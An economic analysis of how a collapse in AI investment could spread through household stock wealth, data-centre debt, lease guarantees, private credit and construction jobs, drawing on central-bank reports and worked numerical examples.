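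Households had more to lose in 2025 than in 2000, and they have still more in 2026. Gopinath's $20 trillion loss was about a third of the $60.7 trillion of shares they owned in mid-2025, according to FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities* (2026). The same proportion of their 2026 holdings of $74.0 trillion is $24.4 trillion, or 75% of GDP. If households cut annual spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, a loss of that size would reduce spending by $659 billion a year, about 2% of GDP.

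Chinn estimated a smaller loss in his reply, Econbrowser's *What If?*. He applied the 26% fall between the end of 2000 and the end of 2001 to about $51 trillion of household shares and mutual funds, for a loss of $13.3 trillion. Consumption would then fall by 1.9% with an MPC of 3 cents, or by 3% with an MPC of 5 cents, spread over several years. But the dot-com crash continued after 2001, and the market eventually lost about half its value. The estimate therefore depends about as much on which part of the crash is used as on the MPC.

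*The Economist* calculates that a crash of this kind would reduce household net worth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP, which it thinks would be enough to cause a recession (The Nightly, *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*). It expects the fall in spending to be much larger than the loss from lower AI investment, because so many of the chips are imported from Taiwan.

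### Who owns the shares

The Magnificent Seven, a group of large technology companies that includes Nvidia and the four main hyperscalers, made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in late 2025. If those seven lost 60% of their value and all other shares held steady, the index would fall by about 20%. For the index to fall by 35%, the other companies would also have to lose about 23%. The other companies could fall that far if investors feared a recession, though they did not in September 2026, when money moved out of chipmakers and into software companies.

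High-income households would bear most of the direct losses. According to RSM, the top fifth of households by income own 87% of shares and mutual funds, worth about $53 trillion, while other households own about $8 trillion. RSM's total is lower than the Federal Reserve's $74.0 trillion mainly because it leaves out retirement accounts.

Retirement accounts spread the exposure more widely, but a saver's reaction would depend on the type of plan. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the balance falls with the market. A worker of 35 might hardly notice, while someone about to retire might cancel a holiday or work for another year. A defined-benefit pension promises a fixed income, so the employer bears the loss. State and local pension funds hold $4.1 trillion of shares, and a 35% fall would cost them $1.4 trillion. Taxpayers might have to make up some of that, but over many years.

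High earners also do a large part of the country's spending, though economists disagree about how much. Of the three estimates RSM cites, one from a government survey that asks households what they buy puts the top fifth's share at 36%, while the Dallas Fed and Moody's get 57% and 59% by subtracting saving from income. The New York Fed (2025) finds that, after adjusting for inflation, spending since 2023 has grown among high-income households, stayed about the same among middle-income households and fallen among low-income households.

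Many commentators conclude that the economy has become more vulnerable to a stock market crash. Axios' *Wall Street is wary of stocks beating the economy* (2025) warns that a large fall could quickly curb spending by the wealthy. The economy's vulnerability depends on how much the wealthy change their spending when their wealth changes, as well as on their share of total spending, so their large share alone does not prove that it has increased.

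### Would the wealthy cut back?

Beach and colleagues tested this with quarterly data that separate the wealth of the top fifth from everyone else's. They found that the top fifth spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while the other four fifths spend 7.5 cents. At these rates, a rich household that lost $3.5 million would cut its yearly spending by $28,000. If a hundred middle-income households lost the same total, $35,000 each, they would cut their combined yearly spending by $262,500.

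Since the top fifth own 87% of shares, the average for share wealth should be roughly:

0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 7.5 ≈ 1.7 cents

Beach and colleagues directly estimated the MPC for shares at just over 1 cent, compared with just over 5 cents for housing. RSM gets a similar 1.2–1.7 cents for shares by combining the Federal Reserve figures with Swedish data. Beach and colleagues also found that the MPC for all wealth fell from 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards, and traced most of the decline to the growing concentration of wealth. On this evidence, concentrated ownership makes the economy less sensitive to a crash. The economics newsletter The Overshoot likewise calls fears of a consumption boom that depends on share prices "misplaced".

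Jason Furman argued in November 2026 that each extra dollar of stock wealth has raised household spending by only about 1 cent since the pandemic. He pointed out that stock wealth has grown enormously, but consumption is not an especially large share of GDP. In his response, *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026), Dean Baker uses the conventional estimate of 3 cents to calculate that a 30% fall in share prices would destroy $24 trillion of wealth and reduce spending by $720 billion, a bit more than 2% of GDP. With Furman's estimate, the cut would be $240 billion.

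Baker suspects that some of the missing spending went into housing. The national accounts treat a home purchase as investment and count the rent the home would earn as the homeowner's consumption. House prices have risen about 20% more than rents since the pandemic, so buyers may feel they are spending more while the accounts show no extra consumption. Baker estimates this gap at $530 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP, but calls the argument speculative.

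The evidence for a figure near 3 cents is stronger. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) compared parts of the US where residents own many shares with parts where they own few. When the national market rose, employment and pay grew more in the places with more share wealth. The growth came in businesses that serve local customers, while employment in industries that sell elsewhere did not change, as one would expect if local shareholders were spending more. The result implies an MPC of 3.2 cents a year. In national data, the effect of higher share prices can be hard to separate from the effect of the good economic news that raised them, and comparing places reduces that problem. But the study's data predate the post-pandemic years on which Furman bases his argument, as do Bigot and Espic's, which end in 2019.

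Some economists think the effect has grown. Ma (2025) reports an Oxford Economics estimate of 5 cents per dollar of share wealth, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Mitra and Rapach also find that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market. Even if the MPC had not changed, a crash would be more damaging than before, because household shareholdings have nearly doubled since the end of 2022 and a given percentage fall now destroys more wealth.

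| MPC for share wealth | Source | Cost of a 20% fall (share of GDP) | Cost of a 35% fall (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Furman, in Baker | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 cents | Top of the range in RSM | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 2.7 cents | Chinn, on Econbrowser | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3.2 cents | Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 cents | Oxford Economics, in Ma | 2.3% | 4.0% |

The 5-cent estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest. Oxford Economics (2025) itself calculated in March 2025 that a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20%, would reduce consumer spending by only 0.3 percentage points that year. At 5 cents, such a fall would eventually reduce spending by more than 2%. Slow adjustment could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

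A range of 1 to 3 cents seems more plausible. At 1 cent, a 35% fall in share prices would do about as much damage as the complete halt in AI investment in the earlier example, which removed 0.9% of GDP over two years. At 3 cents, it would do well over twice as much. The lower estimates could understate the effect of a bust, because they come partly from ordinary swings in share prices. Shareholders who expect a recovery have little reason to cut their spending, but they might cut it if they decided the AI profits were never coming.

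### How quickly spending would fall

Bigot and Espic warn that a sharp fall in share prices could "quickly" reduce consumption, with tighter credit and lower confidence adding to the damage. This is their judgement about crashes, and because they do not estimate separate effects for gains and losses, their results don't show that losses affect spending faster than gains do.

Most of the available evidence on how quickly share prices affect spending comes from price rises. RSM, citing work by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, reports that higher share prices start to affect spending within a quarter but take one to two years to have their full effect. Goldman's figures for 2025 suggest that falling prices can also have some effect within about a quarter.

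A reader's comment on Econbrowser cites the economist Jared Bernstein's argument that losses may have a stronger effect than usual because the economy relies so heavily on high earners. The reader objects that Bernstein also describes these households' spending as relatively steady. Losses might still affect spending faster than gains do, because a crash often brings layoffs and stricter lending, which can force people to cut back at once, whereas gains don't force anyone to spend more.

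Whether consumption shrinks could depend on how quickly households cut back. If they spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a 35% fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by about 3.2%. If consumption would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year, spreading that cut evenly over two years would slow growth to about 0.9% a year. If the whole cut came in one year, consumption would fall by 0.7%.

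The value of household shareholdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If spending takes a year or more to respond, households had not yet spent much of that gain by the autumn. A 20% fall from the June level would return their holdings to roughly where they were in mid-2025. Some of the lost spending would then be increases that had not yet happened, so households would have to cut their existing spending by less than the table implies.

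## How losses would spread through debt and linked contracts

A household whose shares have fallen can wait for prices to recover, but a company with a loan has to make its next payment or default. Debt can therefore spread the losses from one company's disappointing revenue to lenders that never dealt with it, and then to borrowers that have nothing to do with AI. How far losses would spread after an AI bust depends on how much the industry has borrowed, who has promised to pay if a borrower cannot, and where the lenders got their own money.

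### From company profits to borrowed money

Hyperscalers paid for the early boom mostly out of profits, but their capital spending has caught up with the cash their businesses generate. They now rely increasingly on bonds, leases, joint ventures and private credit (loans made by investment funds and other non-bank lenders and not traded on public markets), according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

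The Federal Reserve first examined this borrowing closely in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. Most of the amounts in the table are the Fed's figures, as reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Form of funding | Newest amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other public debt | Over $1.1tn outstanding in October 2026 | Debt tied to "advanced computing" |
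| Debt on company balance sheets | About $800bn | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| Private credit | Roughly $150bn or more | Direct lending funds' loans to AI and IT companies |
| Leases signed but not yet started | Over $1tn | The same seven companies |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $2tn | The same seven companies |

The first two rows count many of the same bonds, so adding the rows together would overstate the total. The private-credit figure is inferred from two findings. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) found that direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These funds manage more than $1 trillion, according to Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026). The resulting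 figure is only a rough guide because it includes ordinary software companies and leaves out private loans from insurers and other lenders.

Bond sales have grown fastest. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt's share of borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from less than 6% to about 31%. Lichtenberg's June article puts AI's share of such borrowing at nearly half, which must rest on a much broader definition of AI.

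#### Obligations outside the balance sheet

The $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees made headlines because none of it appears as debt in the companies' accounts. Much of it is take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. Some is residual value guarantees, which promise to pay the owner of a building or chip if the asset ends up worth less than an agreed amount.

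The total exaggerates the burden, though. The Federal Reserve itself warns that these sums are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. If a company signs leases that cost $50 billion a year for 20 years, the undiscounted total is $1 trillion, but at 6% interest the payments are worth $573 billion today. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4%, or somewhat over $120 billion.

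The European Central Bank's (ECB) count is higher, at more than $4 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The two central banks published within a week of each other, and the trillion-dollar gap between their counts suggests how hard these obligations are to measure.

Van Nieuwerburgh's main example of an off-balance-sheet vehicle is Hyperion, Meta's data centre campus in Louisiana. In a deal that Meta announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the company that owns the site, and Meta kept 20%. Meta rents the campus on renewable leases with an initial term of four years. If Meta leaves in the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value, it owes the owners a guarantee payment, up to a cap. The bonds that paid for the campus run for more than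 20 years. Meta can therefore use the campus without reporting the bonds as its own debt, while the bondholders depend on Meta staying or on its guarantee.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk". A hyperscaler may report little debt while the vehicle that owns its data centre owes a great deal. The arrangements also let weaker companies benefit from a stronger one's credit. An AI lab that cannot borrow billions cheaply can rent from a hyperscaler that can, or have one guarantee its rent.

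### How one cancelled contract could spread

Suppose a neocloud builds a data centre for $100, with $68 for computing hardware and $32 for the building and its power supply, a split close to Van Nieuwerburgh's. It puts in $20 of its own and borrows $80 for five years at 10% interest, so it owes lenders $21.10 a year. An AI lab rents the whole site for $28 a year. After $3 in running costs, the neocloud has $25 a year to pay its lenders, which is $3.90 more than it owes them.

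The lab then misses its revenue target and cuts the contract by a quarter, so rent falls to $21. The running costs barely change, which leaves the neocloud with $18, $3.10 short. A 14% cut would have used up its surplus.

The supplier might still survive if it found another customer for the empty quarter of its capacity. At half the old price, that customer would bring in another $3.50, just enough to cover its payments, and in the shortage of 2026 it could probably charge more than that. But when several labs miss their targets together, all their suppliers look for new customers at once, and rents also fall on capacity still in use as those contracts expire.

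If the neocloud defaults, its lenders can take the site and sell it. Their loss depends on what the hardware fetches.

| Fall in the hardware's resale value | Value of the site | Owner's stake | Lenders' loss on $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $20 | None |
| 25% | $83 | $3 | None |
| 50% | $66 | None | $14 (17.5%) |
| 75% | $49 | None | $31 (39%) |

The owner's $20 protects the lenders until the hardware has lost about 29% of its value. If the hardware loses half its value, the owner loses the full $20 and the lenders recover $66 of their $80. This assumes that the building keeps its full value, which is optimistic if buyers do not want data centres.

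#### Why the age of the chips matters

Chips lose value even without a slump. If they last six years, as Alphabet assumes, and lose value evenly, the $68 of hardware is worth $34 after three years. If the building lasts 20 years, the whole site is then worth about $61.

By that time, the neocloud in the example has repaid more than half of its five-year loan and owes $37, so its lenders are safe. With a 20-year loan at the same interest rate, it would still owe $75, $14 more than the site is worth. A sudden fall in chip prices is therefore most dangerous for lenders to new data centres, and for lenders who financed chips with loans as long as those used for buildings. Because so many data centres are new, much of the debt would be at its most exposed stage if a bust came in 2027.

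The resale prices of AI chips can fall more slowly or more quickly than their accounting value. During a shortage, old chips can hold their value because customers rent whatever they can get. If the shortage ended and newer chips did the same work with less electricity, the old ones could lose in months the value they were expected to lose over years. Lenders have never had to sell large numbers of modern AI chips in a slump, so no one can be sure what they would sell for.

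#### From the failed borrower to sound ones

Other neoclouds own the same kinds of chips, and lenders value those chips by recent sales. A neocloud with a reliable tenant may still be making every payment when its lender lowers the value of its $100 site to $66. If its loan comes due that year, it has to repay $80, but the site now supports a much smaller new loan.

Lenders often borrow too. Suppose a private-credit fund holds $100 of these loans, funded by $50 from investors and $50 from a bank that limits the fund's debt to the value of the investors' share. A 17.5% loss reduces the loans to $82.50 and the investors' share to $32.50. The fund can now owe the bank at most $32.50, so it has to repay $17.50 by selling loans or not renewing them. Its lending falls by $35 in total, twice the original loss.

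A dental chain whose loan matures that month then has to find another lender, even if its business is healthy. The BIS expects this to matter beyond finance, because private credit has become an important source of money for small and medium-sized companies, which create a large share of new jobs. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund said he was most worried about leverage by both borrowers and investors, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*.

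The example describes a fund that lends only to neoclouds. If a fund had the average 15% of its portfolio in such loans, the same percentage loss on those loans would cost it 2.6% of its assets and its investors 5.3% of their money. That would hardly force the fund to stop lending. A credit crunch would therefore require larger losses, funds with much more than the average exposure, or lenders frightened because they could not tell which funds were heavily exposed.

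Suppliers would also spread losses. The engineering firms that build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets, according to the BIS, and some are in debt. A hyperscaler can stop building without losing any income it expected that quarter, but an indebted contractor would lose revenue it needs to pay interest.

#### Guarantees move the loss

Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of the chips that their customers pledge to lenders, according to *美联储重磅报告*, 樊志菁's (2026) summary of the Federal Reserve's report. If a chipmaker had promised that the hardware in the example would be worth at least $50, it would owe $16 when the price fell to $34. The lenders would get all their money back, but the chipmaker would have to pay just as its own sales were collapsing, since both would have the same cause.

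The largest known guarantee is Nvidia's $105 billion of support for the OpenAI campus in Ohio. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the terms, Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, the guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases start, and it shrinks over 20 years. On those terms, Nvidia could not lose the whole amount in a single quarter.

Google has backed Anthropic's leases at a data centre in Kentucky, and *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that such support can also secure rights to the capacity for the guarantor. If the guarantor takes over an unpaid lease and uses the chips itself, they never reach the resale market, which stops the chain of falling prices. This would work for one failed tenant, but it is less plausible if Google had too much capacity of its own.

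### Circular financing and collateral pledged twice

Circular financing usually starts with an investment. The BIS describes chipmakers and hyperscalers buying stakes in AI labs and neoclouds, which in return commit to years of purchases.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a neocloud, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. At the margin that Rasgon's figures imply for Nvidia, the chips cost about $2.6 billion to make, so the chipmaker records a gross profit of about $7.4 billion. It also owns shares that it bought for $10 billion. But the cash it received for the chips was its own investment coming back, so it has about $2.6 billion less cash than when it started. Whether the deal made a profit depends on what the shares turn out to be worth, which in turn depends on whether the neocloud finds customers.

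When a chipmaker buys shares in a neocloud that buys its chips, the arrangement is an ordinary investment if the neocloud succeeds. Manufacturers have long lent to their customers, and a chipmaker may judge a neocloud's prospects better than a bank can. If the neocloud fails, the chipmaker loses its stake and also the future orders that helped to justify its own share price. Investors who owned both companies and thought their risks were separate then find that both depended on the same end customers.

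Circular financing also makes it hard to tell how many of those customers there are. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that it makes underlying demand hard to gauge. For example, an outsider who sees $10 billion of chip sales cannot tell how much the buyer would have ordered with its own money. The BIS counted multi-year commitments announced up to April 2026 and found that circular deals made up a sizeable share of both the labs' funding and their suppliers' future revenue.

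The BIS uses a model of a contest to explain why companies make such commitments. Each company believes that only a few winners will share the market, so it spends more to improve its chances. If four companies each spend $20 billion to compete for a market worth $100 billion, they have $20 billion left between them. If each raises its spending to $30 billion to keep up, nobody's chances improve and together they lose $20 billion. In the BIS simulations, the surplus shrinks as capital spending rises, and it can become negative if AI proves only half as productive as hoped.

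#### The same asset, several lenders

Most data centres have several layers of finance, and a single asset can legally support more than one of them. A neocloud may borrow against its chips. Its landlord may borrow against the rent, which the neocloud pays from the income those chips earn, and the neocloud's parent company may borrow against its shares in the neocloud. The contracts should settle who gets paid first, but all three lenders depend on the same chips earning money, and each may have counted them as its own protection.

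Pledging the same collateral to two lenders who do not know about each other is often fraud. Suppose two lenders each lend $70 against the same $100 of chips, and the chips later sell for $50. A single lender would have recovered 71% of its loan, but the two together recover 36% of the $140 they are owed.

The BIS warns that borrowers could pledge the same assets to more than one lender, because companies disclose so little about these deals, but it does not report a case in AI. There are recent cases elsewhere in private lending. US prosecutors accused executives of Tricolor, a car dealer and lender that collapsed in 2025, of pledging the same loans to more than one lender. The collapses of Tricolor, the car-parts maker First Brands and Britain's Market Financial Solutions left some big banks with large losses, according to the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI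 boom poses risk to financial system*.

Double pledging is harder to check for when every deal is different. Contracts for AI data centres rarely look alike because each one has to match an owner of land and power with a builder, lenders and a tenant, according to The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power*. A lender therefore learns little about one contract by studying another. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that such opacity "can exacerbate selloffs", as investors who cannot tell where the losses are sell everything that might contain them.

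### Who holds the debt

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI boom, according to the Federal Reserve. The figure combines very different risks, since it covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, the vehicles that own AI assets, private-credit funds and electricity utilities. Even a 10% loss on the whole amount, including loans to Microsoft and to power companies, would be about $100 billion. US banks report capital near its highest level on record, so they would probably survive a bust, but they might respond by cutting credit lines to the private-credit funds that lend to other borrowers.

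Other investors own the riskier parts of data-centre debt.

| Holder | Main exposure | What could make it stop lending or sell |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Technology companies, developers, utilities, loans to private-credit funds | Losses at the funds they finance |
| Life insurers | Riskier parts of data-centre debt, private credit | Downgrades, and their own high leverage |
| Pension funds | Private credit | Little in the short run, as they pay out over decades |
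| High-yield bond funds | Riskier parts of data-centre debt | Investors who withdraw their money |
| Business development companies and other private-credit funds | Loans to developers, neoclouds and software companies | Withdrawals, and limits on borrowing from banks |

Business development companies are US funds that lend to smaller companies and sell shares to the public. The Federal Reserve reported in November that their prices had already fallen, that funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than arriving. Limits on withdrawals keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but investors who cannot get their money out are unlikely to add more, so new lending still falls.

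This trouble comes mainly from loans to software companies rather than to AI data centres. According to the Financial Times, investors fear that AI will take business from the heavily indebted software companies that private-credit funds have lent to. Some of these companies may fail if AI succeeds, while some of the funds' data-centre borrowers may fail if it disappoints. An AI bust would therefore make part of the funds' loan book safer, much as software shares rose when chip shares fell in September. How far this would offset losses on data-centre loans depends on the fund. Software companies often borrow from several of these funds at once, according to BIS data.

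In a paper for the ECB's annual forum, Torsten Slok of Apollo (2026) argues that today's mix of lenders is safer than in earlier booms because pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the money and will not need it back for decades. A pension fund with obligations 20 years away can hold the debt of a data centre that lasts 20 years, whereas a bank's depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Slok also cites research finding that insurers bought in downturns when others sold.

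His firm makes such loans, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is sound for buildings. It is weaker for servers, which make up two thirds of the cost and wear out in about six years. A patient lender is not forced to sell at a bad price, but it still loses money if the chips stop bringing in revenue. Zhang Tao of the BIS takes nearly the opposite view of how quickly trouble would spread. In remarks to the South China Morning Post, he warned of an unwinding "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes", because hedge funds and private credit supply so much of the money.

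### The strength of the largest hyperscalers

The best reason to doubt a credit crisis is that the companies at the centre of the boom can repay their debts. The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count had about $800 billion of debt. Barr expected them to pass that level by the end of 2026, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts them above it by June. Market analysts estimate that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow alone is roughly $600 billion a year. If the companies stopped building, they could in principle repay all of the debt in less than a year and a half.

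Leases make little difference to this. A trillion dollars of leases spread over 20 years would cost $50 billion a year, about a twelfth of that cash flow. A home buyer who lost a job in 2006 had no such option, and neither did a telecoms company in 2001 that had borrowed to build and had few paying customers.

However, the hyperscalers would hurt the others if they stopped building. If Meta let a lease expire, for example, it would stop paying rent that its landlord's lenders rely on for repayment. The BIS notes that long leases often contain exit clauses, so lending against a data centre may be as safe as lending to its tenant only until the tenant can next leave. Lenders who charged a low interest rate because the tenant was a hyperscaler should have read those clauses, but some probably did not in the rush to invest.

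The seven companies also differ widely in financial strength. In mid-2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, one step above junk, as its data-centre building used up its cash, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so one more downgrade would force them to sell Oracle's. The Federal Reserve observes that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow limited their need to borrow "at least" until 2026.

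Fitch, another rating agency, called an AI correction one of the biggest credit risks in the world economy. It thought markets could absorb a modest pullback but that a large, long one could spread. It did not expect private credit to endanger the financial system on its own.

### How central banks became more worried

The BIS paper *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate". It expected companies to shift from cash flow to debt to fund their investment, with a fast-growing role for private credit. It also noted that share prices had risen far more than the prices of the same industry's debt. Lenders have more reason than shareholders to focus on failure, because they can get back at most their money with interest, while shareholders' potential gains are unlimited.

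In its June annual report, the BIS described a possible "corporate credit freeze" after an AI bust or a rise in interest rates, and cited the crises of 2008 and March 2020 as precedents. But it added that shares and bonds rarely fall sharply at the same time.

In the five months between the two, war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, oil prices jumped, and investors who had expected central banks to cut interest rates began to expect increases. Investors asked private-credit funds for their money back, and some funds sold assets to pay them. The cost of insuring AI companies' debt against default began to rise, and the industry kept borrowing.

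The two BIS publications conflict less than the headlines suggest. Some of the difference may come from the type of document. The staff paper does not necessarily represent the institution's views, while the annual report is its main yearly statement and is meant partly to warn. The staff paper's mild judgement also depended on AI companies meeting high profit expectations, whereas the annual report mostly considered what would follow if they did not.

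The Federal Reserve also began to pay more attention to data-centre debt. In February its staff were less worried about technology companies' debt than about share prices (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*), although Google had just sold a 100-year bond. In November the Federal Reserve gave data-centre borrowing its own section and published a survey in which 87% of 23 market professionals named AI as a risk to the financial system. That was up from 50% in the spring, when geopolitics and oil ranked highest (Federal Reserve, *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*). The 87% includes people worried about share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so it does not measure concern about debt alone.

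The ECB's warnings grew stronger too, though it still does not think AI would bring down European banks. In May it warned that private credit could amplify financial stress if AI earned less than expected, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB: "AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone"*. European pension funds and insurers had the largest exposure to private credit relative to their assets, but the amounts were fairly small. In November the ECB compared the boom with the dot-com and subprime bubbles. It judged that banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but might suffer through their strong links with other lenders.

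In December 2025 the Bank of England reported industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that losses on this lending could make a fall in share prices more dangerous.

### A partial test in autumn 2026

Credit markets reacted less than stock markets to the sell-offs of autumn 2026. The Federal Reserve's data run to 28 October, so they cover September's call for a slowdown but not November's falls. By then, the extra interest that companies with good credit ratings pay compared with the government had changed little since the spring, while for riskier companies it had risen slightly. Both were still below their long-run medians.

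ECB President Lagarde (2026) wrote in a letter to members of the European Parliament that hyperscalers' heavy borrowing had raised their own borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. The effect on similar companies that wanted to sell bonds was small and temporary, and there was no significant effect on government borrowing costs. This is evidence that AI borrowing was not yet crowding out other companies in Europe, but it is less relevant to a bust, when the problem would be frightened lenders rather than too many bonds.

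Weaker borrowers looked less secure. November's fear that Nvidia would stop backing the neoclouds mattered to lenders as well as shareholders. If lenders accept a neocloud's chips as collateral partly because of Nvidia's backing, losing that backing could raise the neocloud's borrowing costs even before it lost any customers. SoftBank has for years borrowed against its stake in the chip designer Arm. A fall in Arm's shares, such as the one in September, reduces the value of the collateral for those loans at the same time as doubts about OpenAI reduce the value of SoftBank's investments.

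Hoffman (2026) reports in *Quinn Emanuel issues warning over data-center financing* that the law firm wrote a memo in March setting out worst cases for data-centre debt, and that the memo was circulating on Wall Street by October.

The losses would start with a lab cutting its contracts, a step that has not really been tested. Anthropic has the largest obligations. Fortune reported that Anthropic's 2 November filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The Information's headline figure for Anthropic's compute deals is $517 billion in 11 months.

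If Anthropic's commitments fell evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion. One more quarter of growth at the latest pace of 47% would take annual revenue to $100 billion, so the commitments are plausible for a company growing this fast. But if growth stopped now, Anthropic's revenue would not cover its computing, let alone its staff. It would have to raise money from investors who had just seen the growth stop, or renegotiate with suppliers such as Google, which also owns shares in Anthropic and guarantees some of its rent.

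## What a halt would do to jobs

A halt in AI investment would hit a labour market in which few people lose jobs and few find them. US employers shed 6,000 payroll jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but only because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Revisions also lowered the earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, leaving an average gain of 47,000 a month over the three months to November.

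### Why low hiring makes layoffs worse

Employers laid off or discharged only 1% of their workers in October and hired 3.4%, as Irwin (2026) shows in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. In 2019 the hiring rate was about 3.9%. In a workforce of 159 million, the half-point difference means roughly 800,000 fewer hires a month, so someone who loses a job now is competing for fewer jobs.

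Suppose a million people lose their jobs at once. If 30% of those still looking find work each month, about 118,000 are unemployed after six months. If only 20% do, the number more than doubles to 262,000. After six months without work, people's savings and unemployment benefits are often running out. In October, unemployed people had already been looking for work for an average of 27 weeks, though the median was only 12, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

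How quickly workers laid off in a halt would find new jobs depends on why hiring is so low, and economists disagree about that. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers can't find people to hire, since the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. If he is right, other employers would quickly hire electricians from cancelled data centres. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a "low hire, low fire" economy with little demand for workers, in which those electricians could wait months for work.

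The evidence for a worker shortage is mixed. Job openings rose in October to 4.6% of all positions, the highest rate since May 2024, which fits a shortage. But hourly pay grew by only 3% over the year to November, less than inflation, and employers desperate for staff usually raise pay faster. The shortage is probably real in some construction trades and weak or absent elsewhere.

### Jobs that depend directly on the boom

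Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction employment tied to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The estimate was 212,000 in June. Because it is relative to construction as a whole and not a count of workers on building sites, a decline in housebuilding could raise it without anyone being hired for a data centre.

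The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no category for AI jobs, but its industry figures show where the boom might have added workers.

| Industry | Jobs in October 2026 | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-residential building trades, such as electricians | 2,949,000 | +101,000 |
| Other non-residential and civil construction | 2,165,000 | +64,000 |
| Architecture and engineering services | 1,787,000 | +50,000 |
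| Fabricated metals and machinery | 2,573,000 | +49,000 |
| Electrical equipment and appliances | 448,000 | +19,000 |
| Chips and other electronic components | 377,000 | +7,000 |
| Computers and communications equipment | 184,000 | +4,000 |
| Utilities | 612,000 | +10,000 |
| Scientific research and development | 925,000 | +18,000 |
| Cloud computing, hosting and data processing | 455,000 | −26,000 |
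| Computer systems design | 2,354,000 | −26,000 |

This table does not show employment at AI start-ups separately, because they are spread across the last three rows and software publishing. They may be few, but many depend on investors' money and would have to cut staff within months if it stopped.

Adding a year's job growth in engineering, manufacturing, utilities and research to Goldman's figure of 319,000 for construction gives roughly 480,000 jobs, or 0.3% of US payroll employment. Some of the added jobs are unrelated to AI, but the total leaves out workers who switched to AI orders without changing employer, such as those at a transformer factory that used to supply housing estates. About half a million seems a fair guess for the number of jobs at direct risk.

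The cloud row shows how few people it takes to run the equipment. Employment in cloud computing, hosting and data processing fell by 5% during a year of record data-centre construction, although some of the hyperscalers' staff are counted in other industries, such as retail for Amazon. Building a data centre takes electricians, pipefitters, steelworkers and crane operators for a year or two. After that, the servers mostly run unattended, though the site still needs technicians, guards and people to maintain the cooling. When Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in 2024, it expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs.

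Data-centre construction jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new sites. If the 319,000 jobs disappeared evenly over two years as builders finished current sites, the loss would be about 13,000 a month, compared with about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month. Some rural counties would suffer badly, but the national unemployment rate would barely change.

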